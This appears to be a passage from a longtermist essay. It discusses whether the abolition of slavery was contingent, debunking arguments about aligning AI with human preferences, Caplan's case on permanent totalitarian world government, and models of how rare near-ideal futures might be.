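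MacAskill points to other strokes of luck. If Britain had kept its American colonies, plantation owners would have had more influence in London. In France, people came to associate abolition with revolutionary violence, and the cause struggled. Even after 1807, British emancipation could have taken decades longer. Two of its leading campaigners died between 1833 and 1838, and the historian Michael Taylor thinks the movement might have stalled if it had not won by then. In 1824 another leader, Fowell Buxton, would reportedly have been satisfied with abolition within seventy years.

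It is less clear how contingent this makes abolition, partly because Brown has described it in different ways. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes that ended slavery were "very unlikely". In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he denies that abolition was inevitable but says he is not calling it "unlikely or highly contingent". In remarks quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, MacAskill says only that abolition was "at least arguably" contingent to a significant degree. Wyman-McCarthy reports that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable, but an event that was not inevitable could still have had a 95% chance of happening.

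### Other routes to the same result

The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks MacAskill gives too much credit to moral persuasion. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, he complains that MacAskill neglects revolution, war and the compensation paid to slave owners, and treats slave revolts mainly as something that triggered or prevented moral change.

This criticism also bears on how likely abolition was. The people of Haiti freed themselves by force, and France passed its law of 1794 partly to keep control of that colony. In the United States, the North came to use emancipation as a way to win the Civil War. Rulers in Russia, Prussia and Austria ended serfdom largely because they thought it weakened their armies. If several pressures were pushing societies towards abolition, slavery might have ended even if the London campaign had failed.

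However, these pressures were not independent. Vermont acted ten years before the London campaign began and Haiti's revolution needed no British model, so Brown goes too far in saying that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. But Vermont's constitution came out of the American Revolution, and Haiti's uprising took place during the French one. Both belong to the same few decades of upheaval around the Atlantic, so they add less evidence than two abolitions in unconnected civilisations would. Resistance alone also cannot explain the timing. Enslaved people had always wanted their freedom, but no revolt before Haiti's had won lasting freedom for a whole society.

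The historian David Eltis is more optimistic. He thinks abolition became very likely once liberal ideas took hold in north-western Europe, because anyone who believes in equal rights has trouble defending slavery. MacAskill answers that people can live with an inconsistency for a very long time, and that liberal states kept conscription and prison labour. He also doubts that there was a wider trend away from forced labour. Serfdom gave way to free labour in western Europe after the Black Death but grew harsher in parts of eastern Europe. In China, several rulers tried to restrict or abolish slavery, but it returned under new dynasties.

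Brown gave no weight to the theory that wealth and education gradually make people more humane, because the richest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, had cited evidence for it from surveys in which people in richer countries care more about individual freedom. Brown also thinks some reforms helped cause others. The movement for women's rights grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, and the American civil rights movement later helped to make gay rights possible. If he is right, one lucky success could have set off a whole series of reforms, which would make the series much weaker evidence that societies tend to improve.

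### What one success can show

Abolition's success is some evidence that it was likely. If one theory gave it an 80% chance of happening by now and another gave it 20%, its success favours the first theory by four to one. But people discuss abolition as a test of moral progress because it succeeded. A fair sample would also include the errors that societies never corrected, and people who still make those errors cannot include them because they don't recognise them as errors.

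The likelihood of abolition also depends on how long a society has. If a slaveholding society has a 20% chance of abolishing slavery in each century, it has a 67% chance of doing so within five centuries and an 89% chance within ten. Any particular campaign would probably fail, but abolition would still be likely eventually. With a 5% chance per century, the chance of abolition within ten centuries is only 40%.

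A society can also go backwards. Let *a* be the chance per century that a slaveholding society abolishes slavery, and *r* the chance per century that a free society brings it back. If both stay constant, then over a very long time:

share of time without slavery = *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

If *a* is 20% and *r* is 5%, the society is free of slavery 80% of the time, but if both are 5%, it is free only half the time. Twentieth-century history suggests that *r* is above zero. It also shows that a relapse can be brief, although Nazi forced labour ended because other countries defeated Germany.

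Most of the historical evidence concerns delays of decades. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, but that doesn't settle whether it could have lasted another thousand years. MacAskill suggests that abolition might have been contingent on a scale of centuries or even millennia, but no historian can test that. A delay of two hundred years would have been terrible for the many millions of people enslaved during it, but it would make little difference to the value of the next million years unless lock-in came first. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes MacAskill's comparison of history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not once it has set. If lock-in had happened in 1750, the world would still have slavery, even if abolition was only a century or two away.

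### Should AI adopt human preferences?

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, apply a similar worry to AI. They write that, given humanity's moral track record, aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". They mention the track record only in passing, and their argument is mostly about evolution.

An evolutionary debunking argument tries to undermine a value by explaining where it came from. Dale and Saad illustrate the idea with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that a pill gave her this belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has any reason to hold it. Natural selection similarly shaped human values by favouring those that helped people reproduce, whether or not they were morally correct. If nothing else supports those values, people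 have no good reason to trust them.

The argument can cast doubt on all moral values or only some. A global version implies that people cannot even make a reasonable guess about what is right. A local version might cast doubt only on favouritism towards one's own group or species, on the grounds that such favouritism evolved from tribal loyalty. Dale and Saad point out that even a bad argument could matter, because a capable AI might find it convincing and change its values. They do not claim that any of these arguments succeeds.

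The global version is hard to reconcile with the appeal to history. Anyone who says that past generations were wrong about slavery is trusting present moral judgement, which nobody should trust if the global version is right. The local version is easier to reconcile with it, since slaveholders often relied on the kind of group favouritism that this version is meant to discredit.

A sceptic could also extend the debunking strategy from evolution to history. If it was a matter of luck whether people came to oppose slavery, their opposition may be no better founded than the belief about baobabs. One reply draws on Brown's view that people disapproved of slavery long before the campaign, and that luck mainly affected when they acted on their disapproval.

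This distinction also matters for AI. Suppose someone in 1750 had built a powerful AI and trained it to give people what their behaviour showed they wanted. It would have supplied cheap sugar and kept the plantations running. An AI that followed the same people's values on reflection might have ended slavery, if Brown is right that they already half knew it was wrong. Dale and Saad recognise that "human preferences" could mean either, and the track record counts much more heavily against the first.

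It also matters whose preferences the AI counts. Enslaved people risked mutilation and death to escape, so an AI that gave everyone's wishes proper weight would have had a strong reason to free them, even though slavery suited the slaveholders. The history of slavery is therefore mainly evidence against aligning AI with the preferences of people with power. This argument does not protect animals or any future digital minds, whose interests human preferences may leave out altogether.

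Dale and Saad expect AI that follows present values to cause a moral catastrophe if those values are badly wrong, but they concede that it may be no worse than the catastrophes people already cause by acting on the same values. AI could, however, carry out those values more thoroughly and perhaps make them permanent. The claim that alignment could "just as easily" cause catastrophe as prevent it is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. People's track record shows that they can be disastrously wrong, but it gives no reason to think that an AI with values of its own, possibly indifferent to human life, would do as well as an aligned one.

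### The cost of caution

Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little rather than too much, and that people be able to correct them. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead. The child must avoid any goal that would destroy her whole future, but she can make smaller mistakes as long as she eventually overcomes them.

They propose an AI parliament of systems with very different outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. Their example is three copies of the language model GPT-4, one trained to argue as a utilitarian, one as a believer in moral duties and one as a defender of common-sense morality. If a clever argument persuaded one of them that killing someone was acceptable, the others would probably block it.

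The same rule can block good changes. Suppose a parliament has ten members and each independently has a 90% chance of supporting a good reform. If the rule requires unanimity, the reform passes only about 35% of the time. Under such a rule in 1787, a single defender of the slave trade could have vetoed abolition. Dale and Saad expect most of the parliament's errors to be failures to act, which people could correct by changing its members. They also admit that the design suits only situations where waiting is safer than acting, with combat and motorway driving as exceptions. Slavery is another exception, because delaying abolition kept people enslaved.

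Anyone who wants to protect the future from bad values faces a dilemma. Preventing values from changing also preserves their flaws, but letting them change risks losing something like sympathy, perhaps with nobody left who misses it. Many planters thought abolition was a disaster, so strong disapproval at the time is a poor guide to which changes are losses. What people would endorse on reflection can't be directly observed either.

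If value is fragile, the dilemma is worse, because preserving present values is safe only if they are almost exactly right, and the history of slavery gives us little reason to think they are. Someone who thinks value is robust can worry less about both drift and lock-in, as long as neither leads too far from what matters.

### Protecting the conditions for change

The best reply is that people can protect the conditions under which values improve without deciding in advance what those values should become. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls this idea "viatopia", meaning a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a nearly ideal outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that in such a world the risk of permanent catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.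 He believes nobody today knows what the best futures would look like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake.

The history of abolition supports parts of this proposal. According to Brown, the Quakers could turn against slavery partly because they had no fixed creed and made more room for dissenters than other churches did. Early Quaker critics of slavery needed a group that would keep listening to them, but they didn't need to know in full what a just society would look like.

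But thoughtful discussion was not enough to end slavery. Many people had thought about it, found it appalling and carried on as before. Abolition also required revolts, political rivalry and sometimes war. A society that wants to keep correcting itself would therefore have to give the people it harms some way to make their complaints hard to ignore, or an injustice might continue for centuries despite thoughtful discussion.

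Viatopia also cannot be completely neutral about values. Britain used its navy and its diplomats to spread abolition to countries that did not want it. Some of those countries might have kept their slaves in a world that let every moral view flourish. But if one power could impose its morality everywhere, it would impose its moral mistakes too. Viatopia therefore has to include at least a few fixed commitments, such as freedom to dissent and a ban on owning people. It would preserve something close to what Yudkowsky calls "metamorals" and leave most other values open to change.

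Those few commitments could be mistaken too, but people are more likely to get a short list right than a complete account of what matters. People can also make many of their decisions temporary. If a law expires unless it is renewed, a later generation can drop a mistaken law without having to defeat everyone who benefits from it.

British abolitionists could publish pamphlets, petition Parliament and organise a boycott of sugar grown by enslaved people. Wyman-McCarthy recounts that a conservative backlash against the French Revolution halted their progress for a time, and that the movement recovered because activists persisted and enslaved people kept resisting. A government that could silence both groups might have stopped the movement permanently.

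## A dictatorship that never ends

Several twentieth-century governments silenced their critics and tried to control almost everything else their subjects said and did. Most did not last long. Nazi Germany fell after twelve years. The Soviet Union lasted seventy-four, but it killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953.

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that such governments could have lasted much longer, and that a future one might last indefinitely if it ruled the whole world.

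Most dictators mainly want to stay in power. Totalitarian rulers also want to remake human behaviour so that people willingly serve the state instead of pursuing their own concerns. Caplan thinks these rulers needed only a small part of their violence to keep power, and used the rest to force people to change. He cites estimates that they killed more than 100 million civilians, including about 65 million in Maoist China, 25 million under the Nazis and 20 million in the Soviet Union.

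### What happened after the founders died

Stephen Clare, in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, names three forces that have brought totalitarian regimes down: foreign rivals, resistance at home and succession. Caplan puts most weight on succession. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but Caplan sees no reason why Hitler could not have ruled for life if he had followed the less aggressive foreign policy his own generals wanted. The regime would still have had to replace him when he died.

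In the Soviet Union, several leading Communists competed to succeed Stalin, and Nikita Khrushchev won. He released most of the slave labourers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised loyal party members. His colleagues later removed him and stopped public discussion of the party's "mistakes", but they did not bring back mass killing. By 1985 the party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms soon escalated beyond his control. The Communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later.

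China changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping took over after a brief power struggle. He in practice returned most farming to private hands and let markets grow. The party kept its monopoly on power, so Caplan says China went from totalitarian to authoritarian.

Caplan argues that these systems ended because later leaders became unwilling to keep sacrificing so many lives and so much wealth. Many people assume that they ended because they didn't work, but he replies that they were most secure when they worked worst, since nobody came close to overthrowing Stalin or Mao while millions starved. A more ruthless party could have kept such leaders out by considering only hardliners for the top job, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

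These leaders lost faith partly because, as senior officials, they travelled more than anyone else and saw that freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off from the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and falls behind. Caplan expects isolation to protect a regime for a few generations, until its neighbours become strong enough to remove it at little risk to themselves.

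North Korea is a difficult case for this theory. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, and power has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011. Neither heir dismantled the system, even though a famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of people and South Korea grew far richer. By most accounts Kim Jong-un went to school in Switzerland, which should have weakened his commitment. But an heir who loses faith in the system still has reason to keep it, because he may lose his family's position and possibly his life if it falls, whereas a party official can hope to prosper under a new one. North Korea's nuclear weapons also let it deter much stronger countries despite its poverty.

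The Kims show that a family can sometimes solve the succession problem, but two handovers are weak evidence of how reliably families can do so. If each handover had only a 50% chance of producing a committed ruler, both would still succeed a quarter of the time.

### Taking away the checks

Under a world government, officials would have no richer country to visit, no foreign army could invade, and the regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation would even help, because "Avoid all change" is easier to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, could be nearly as stable. The main danger to those states would be secession, since any new country might liberalise and make the others look bad.

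Better surveillance would make revolt harder, but Caplan doubts that it would make totalitarianism last much longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the whole Soviet population afraid. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, a study of more than 2,000 regimes of all kinds between 1789 and 2016, supports his emphasis on insiders, finding that regimes most often end through coups or through changes guided by the people in power. Cameras in every home would do little to prevent either, though recordings of officials' private conversations might expose a coup before it began.

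The greater danger to a totalitarian regime is a secret sceptic who rises through the party, as Gorbachev may have done. Caplan suggests that brain scans might one day expose such people, or that new drugs might make people docile without making them less productive. A regime could also use genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of the party, or breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. Genes only partly determine political views, so these tests would often be wrong. But the regime could miss some sceptics as long as one was very unlikely to reach the top.

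Another solution is a ruler who does not die of old age. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. Some rulers have tried to live longer. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-sung funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and the president of Kazakhstan spent millions on research that reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink.

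Longer-lived rulers and better screening of successors would both make a totalitarian regime more likely to last. If each ruler lasts 25 years, the regime needs about 40 successions to survive a thousand years. If each succession has a 95% chance of producing another committed totalitarian, the chance that all 40 do so is only 13%. Better screening that raised 95% to 99% would increase this to 67%. If rulers instead lasted 200 years, the regime would need only about five successions, and even at 95% each, the chance that all five produced a committed totalitarian would be 77%.

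However, life extension prevents only natural deaths, and regimes survive those more easily than other changes of leader. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor report that 79 autocrats died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, and five years later in 76%. After other changes of leader, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor explain that the officials around a dead ruler had chosen to support him and want to keep their privileges, so they have good reason to unite behind a replacement.

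These figures show that a dictatorship often outlives the dictator, but not that his successors share his aims, so they may not count against Caplan's emphasis on succession. The same parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, so both regimes survived by the study's definition.

Violent deaths seem to have larger effects. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compared successful assassinations with attempts that failed, partly by luck, and found that killing an autocrat led, on average, to a lasting move towards democracy. A ruler who never aged would still have to fear assassins, and ambitious colleagues might lose patience if they could never expect a vacancy.

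### How long dictatorships have lasted

The best evidence on how long dictatorships last covers autocracies in general, few of which were totalitarian. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz track 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the group that holds power and its rules for choosing leaders, so one regime can have many leaders. The average regime lasted about 14 years, twice as long as the average leader. Military regimes had about a 13% chance of ending each year, compared with about 2% for monarchies.

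When one dictatorship falls, another often replaces it. Geddes and colleagues found that this happened after more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down. In Iran, for example, a revolution removed the Shah in 1979, and a government of Muslim clerics took his place.

Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues argue in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* that regimes which began in violent social revolutions have lasted especially long. Those in Russia, China, Cuba and Vietnam all lasted more than half a century. If a world government began democratically, as Caplan expects, a dictatorship that grew out of it might lack whatever made these regimes durable.

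All these regimes had neighbours, foreign enemies and places where their critics could go. A world government would have none of these, so the figures are a useful starting point, but it might last much longer than any of these regimes.

### The odds of lasting a thousand years

If a regime has the same chance *h* of collapsing each year, then:

chance of lasting *n* years = (1 − *h*)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the two rates from Geddes and colleagues and to three lower ones.

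| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 1 in 1.1 million | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2% (monarchies) | 13% | 1 in 600 million | Practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A regime with a 1% risk of falling each year would be twice as secure as the average monarchy, yet it would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, it would have a better than one in three chance of lasting that long. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million.

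A regime's yearly risk of ending also has to stay low. At a constant 0.1% a year, a regime has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If a weak ruler or a long famine raises the risk to 2% a year for one of those ten centuries, that chance falls to about 5%. A permanent dictatorship would therefore need a method of control that kept working through every crisis.

These numbers are less reassuring if nobody knows the true risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a world dictatorship would have a 1% yearly risk of ending, and a 10% chance that its yearly risk would be only 0.1%. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would then be 3.7%, or about 1 in 27, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the regime is unusually durable. Using the average yearly risk of 0.91% would wrongly put the chance at about 1 in 9,300. Someone who thinks permanent control is probably impossible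 may therefore still have reason to worry about it.

One dictatorship could also follow another. If a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year and another dictatorship replaces it half the time, people have a 0.5% chance of escaping dictatorship in any year. The chance of a thousand years without escape is then about 1 in 150, compared with 1 in 23,000 for a single regime lasting that long. But the official ideology might change many times, and a new ruler might loosen control, so this would be less like lock-in than a single regime that never fell would be.

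### What could still bring it down

One objection is that a stagnant economy would eventually ruin any such regime. Caplan notes that misery did not topple Stalin or Mao, which is strong evidence about a ruler's lifetime but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. George Anderson, a former Canadian official, writes that Gorbachev hoped his reforms would address deep political and economic weaknesses, but that they brought down the party instead. Economic failure can therefore threaten a regime by persuading its leaders to take risks. Caplan could answer that Soviet leaders knew how badly their economy was doing because they could compare it with the West's, and that rulers of the whole world would have no such comparison. But they might still remember a richer past. Their brain scanners and longevity treatments would also depend on laboratories, factories and skilled engineers, which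 might be hard to maintain after centuries of stagnation.

People in totalitarian states are also afraid to report bad news, since a warning can sound like disloyalty. Caplan's example is Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. A world government would have no foreign invaders, but its officials might hide a crop failure or a new disease until it was too late to act. Caplan notes that totalitarian regimes can be very effective once their leaders take a problem seriously, as when Stalin made nuclear weapons his highest priority. A disaster the regime failed to notice in time could end the dictatorship, but it might also kill the people living under it.

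Splits within the elite are harder to prevent. Brain scans might identify people who doubt the ideology, but sincere believers can also fight over who should lead, as Stalin's possible successors did even though they were all Communists. A world government would also need regional officials with their own police and soldiers, and any of these officials might break away. The regime could rotate them or have them watch one another, but these measures would have to keep working for a very long time.

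These objections suggest that a ruler would need to do more than remove the outside world, because ambition and incompetence would remain inside the regime. They do not show that permanent dictatorship is impossible.

### Values that never change

Cultural drift can destroy something valuable because people stop caring about it, but a permanent dictatorship can cause a similar loss even if nobody's values change. After a thousand years, its subjects might want freedom, friendship and honest conversation as much as ever but have no power to get them. The ruler's values might stay fixed too, which would be a problem because no kinder ruler would ever replace him.

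A dictatorship that never ends meets all three conditions for a route without AI. The difference in values is there from the start, because the ruler already wants something that most people would reject on reflection. His power amplifies the difference, and his control over opponents and successors prevents correction. Under such control, the unease about slavery that many people felt in 1750 might never have led to abolition.

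The two dangers can combine. If a regime used drugs or genetic engineering to make people docile, it might need very little violence, because people would want to do what it asked. Caplan compares this to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. After a few generations, there might be nobody left who missed what had been lost, as in the worst kind of drift. A visitor would find such a society much less frightening than Stalin's, but it might be even harder to change.

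A permanent dictatorship could be terrible even if value isn't fragile. A regime that tortures its opponents is bad on almost any view, and one that avoids all change may not optimise anything very intensely. Most of the loss might come from what the regime prevented, such as discoveries, new ways of life and perhaps the settlement of other worlds. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction, because people would still be alive to suffer.

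### World government as a cure and a danger

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admits this is guesswork, but uses numbers because they make disagreements clearer. He also says how his estimate would change under different conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No further condition | 5% |
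| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two rows show how much of his worry depends on political unification. Together with the 5%, they imply that he gives a single world state at most about a 20% chance, since a higher chance would push the overall figure above 5%.

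Other estimates are no more certain. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at about 0.3%, based on a 25% chance that technology, especially AI, makes it possible, a 25% chance that someone tries and a 5% chance that they succeed. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus quotes the same article as giving about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the article's present figure. He thinks the risk of a regime controlling a significant part of the future is considerably higher than 1 in 30,000.

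In 2008, Caplan thought a world government was unlikely soon but might emerge gradually over a few centuries. He pointed to the European Union, where countries that had fought each other for generations were giving up some of their independence without being conquered. He also imagined that a global environmental agency might keep gaining powers, because environmental rules affect so much of the economy. Britain's departure from the European Union in 2020 showed that countries can take such powers back.

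Many proposals for world government are meant to prevent other disasters. Assadi and Bostrom both discuss it as a way to stop competition from destroying what people value, and others want stronger global institutions to control dangerous technologies. Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could lead people to create a government more dangerous than the threat it was meant to prevent. He accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action. But he thinks people have often underrated moderation. He notes that some countries grew rich without a great campaign against poverty, while people starved in others that fought "total war" on it.

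His figures give a rough way to weigh this choice. If unification raises the risk of a thousand-year dictatorship from 0.1% to 25%, and such a dictatorship is as bad as extinction, then unification is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least about 25 percentage points. If the world government has only a 1% chance of becoming totalitarian, a reduction of about one point is enough. The required reduction is smaller if the dictatorship would eventually end and leave people free to rebuild, and larger if life under it would be worse than extinction.

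Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start as a democracy, but that it might become totalitarian once no free country remained outside it. Bostrom also suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to dominate the rest, but Caplan doubted that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

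Readers had a similar argument in the comments on Caplan's 2005 Econlib summary of the chapter. One thought a good constitution could divide power, and that a would-be world dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for taking more power. Another answered that governments already ignore their constitutions and would do so even more readily if nobody could leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also argues that people who suffered under a world government could not "vote with their feet".

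Countries can cooperate without giving up their independence. Caplan wants them to trade freely while remaining politically separate, because governments that compete for people and investment have a reason to treat citizens well. 80,000 Hours accepts that some dangers may require strong global institutions and suggests working out which dangers individual states could handle instead. An international agency might, for example, have the right to inspect laboratories but no army or power to tax. It would prevent fewer disasters than a world government could, but if one member country became a dictatorship, that country's officials could still see how people lived in the others.

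## A rich and free world that makes a moral mistake

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future that almost nobody living in it would want to change, unlike a dictatorship, which many people would change if they could. The essay argues that even this future could miss most of the value within humanity's reach.

"No Easy Eutopia" gives the example of a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures to join. They bargain instead of going to war, science advances without endangering anyone, and Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

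Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this world would be far better than the present one. To compare it with what humanity could have had, they use a scale on which extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. A future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly-great" and one worth more than 0.9 a "eutopia".

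### Mistakes that nobody would complain about

A common-sense utopia may be too small. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times more than a civilisation around one star. But the people in the smaller civilisation might never think of this as a loss, because a larger population would not make them any happier.

Making the population larger could also be the mistake. Suppose the same resources could support either a trillion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 10 each, or ten billion people with 100 each. On the "total view", which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is ten times better. On a "critical-level" view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 12, the larger population scores minus 2 trillion and the smaller one plus 880 billion. A society that followed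 the wrong theory would either lose nine-tenths of the possible value or make the world worse than an empty one.

Digital minds raise a similar problem, because they could greatly outnumber biological people. If the law treated them as property, they might live much worse lives than they could have, even if they never suffered. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. But if they had full voting rights and multiplied quickly, they would soon control society. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance would consider that a disaster.

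People also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only conscious experience matters, others think it matters whether people get what they want, and a third group adds goods such as knowledge and friendship. All three groups favour much the same policies today, but they could favour different ones once engineers can design new kinds of mind, just as the two planners disagreed over enjoyment and variety. A hedonist would consider a universe of machines in permanent bliss close to ideal, while someone who cares about friendship and achievement would consider it nearly worthless.

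If space resources go to whoever claims them first, a few determined groups of early settlers could end up with nearly everything humanity will ever reach. Equal shares would avoid this, but many owners might waste theirs, particularly if they could not easily trade. Some environmentalists would want to keep most of the universe as a nature reserve, while other people would see every barren planet as a wasted opportunity.

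A society might also care too little about the distant future. If it values each year 2% less than the year before, all the years after the first two centuries together count for less than one present year, so it would give up a million good years after that point for one extra good year now.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these questions often have no safe answer, meaning one that guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. They do not say which answers are right. They add that people with very different outlooks already think the world is in a moral catastrophe. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and others point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Factory farming may cause enough suffering to cancel most of the gains in human wellbeing. These judgements cannot all be right, but they show that a society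 can live comfortably with something many thoughtful people consider terrible.

Such mistakes could be harder to correct than slavery was, because the victims may be unable to resist. Chickens cannot revolt, and people who were never born cannot ask for a larger population. Engineers could even design digital minds that never object to their treatment. People settling space would then spread the mistake across the universe, even if nobody's values had changed or critics had been silenced.

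### Five factors multiplied together

A world with so many good things in it might still not be mostly-great. To show why, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that the value of the future is the product of its scores on several factors, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity. Each score is a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely and no score affecting another.

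If a future's value is the product of several factors, one low score can ruin an otherwise excellent future. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. They compare this to someone whose life is going very well except for severe depression, which may leave that person's wellbeing much closer to average than to that of the best lives.

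With five factors, the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A quarter of futures score above 0.034, and one in a thousand scores above 0.48. If 0.48 is the score of the best feasible future, a mostly-great future must score at least 0.24, and only about 1.5% of futures do.

The example uses the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, but the essay's formal definition uses the 99.99th. Using the 99.99th raises the best feasible score to 0.64 and the mostly-great threshold to 0.32, which about 0.6% of futures reach. The number of factors matters more than the choice of percentile. At the 99.9th percentile, 6% of futures are mostly-great with three factors, and fewer than 0.5% are with ten. Nobody knows how many factors there are, or whether they are separate enough to count.

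It also matters whether the factors are independent and how they combine. The table compares five ways of scoring the same five factors.

| How the five factors combine | Average future, compared with the best feasible one | Mostly-great futures (best feasible = 99.9th percentile) | Mostly-great futures (best feasible = 99.99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 6.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
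| Multiplied, with one shared score half the time | 10% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Multiplied, always with one shared score | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Geometric mean, independent | 47% | 41% | 35% |
| Simple average, independent | 58% | 69% | 62% |

The factors are probably correlated. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds is more likely to think carefully about population size, and a society that ignores one group's interests may ignore another's. In the second row, a common cause of this kind gives all five factors the same score in half of all futures. This makes mostly-great futures more than four times as common as in the first row. But even if the scores always matched, seven out of eight futures would still not be mostly great.

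Adding the factors changes the result much more, as it did with the ten goods. Addition makes sense if a happy, free world with little diversity has lost only the value of diversity, but not if happiness is worthless without freedom.

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product, so it ranks futures in the same order. But about two in five futures are mostly-great under the geometric mean, compared with one or two in a hundred under the product. Two people could therefore agree about which of any two futures is better and still disagree about whether mostly-great futures are rare.

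Someone who values a future by the product of its five factor scores would disagree about risk with someone who uses their geometric mean. If a future scored 0.5 on all five factors, the first would give it up for a 7% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, while the second would want at least a 58% chance. Moorhouse and MacAskill's model makes great futures rare partly because it assumes an extreme willingness to gamble.

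The model also allows any factor to fall to zero. If no single mistake could destroy more than half the value, each factor would score between 0.5 and 1, and the average future would be worth at least 24% of the best feasible one.

### Fussy and easygoing views

To see whether such low scores are reasonable, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare different theories of value. They call a view "fussy" if, on that view, mostly-great futures are very unlikely (say, below 1%) unless people try much harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, and "easygoing" if a wide range of futures would count as mostly-great. The five-factor model is fussy by this standard if the best feasible future is the 99.99th percentile, but not quite if it is the 99.9th.

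On a linear view, using twice as many resources equally well produces twice as much value. Humanity might be able to reach 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. People would also have to use the galaxies well. If they settled 70% of them and achieved 70% of the possible value in each, the future would achieve 49% of the possible value and just miss being mostly-great.

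Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most uses would fall far short of 70%. They expect the best possible experiences to be far better than nearly all others, and cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built, and an intense experience isn't necessarily a valuable one. But the number of galaxies alone is enough to make linear views fussy.

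Other views are "bounded", meaning that value can approach some maximum but never exceed it. Such a view would be easygoing if a modest civilisation could get close to the maximum. But if the bound applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny addition to a huge total. Humanity's second galaxy would then add practically as much value as its first, just as a millionaire who finds two coins gains practically as much from the second as from the first. The view would therefore work like a linear one.

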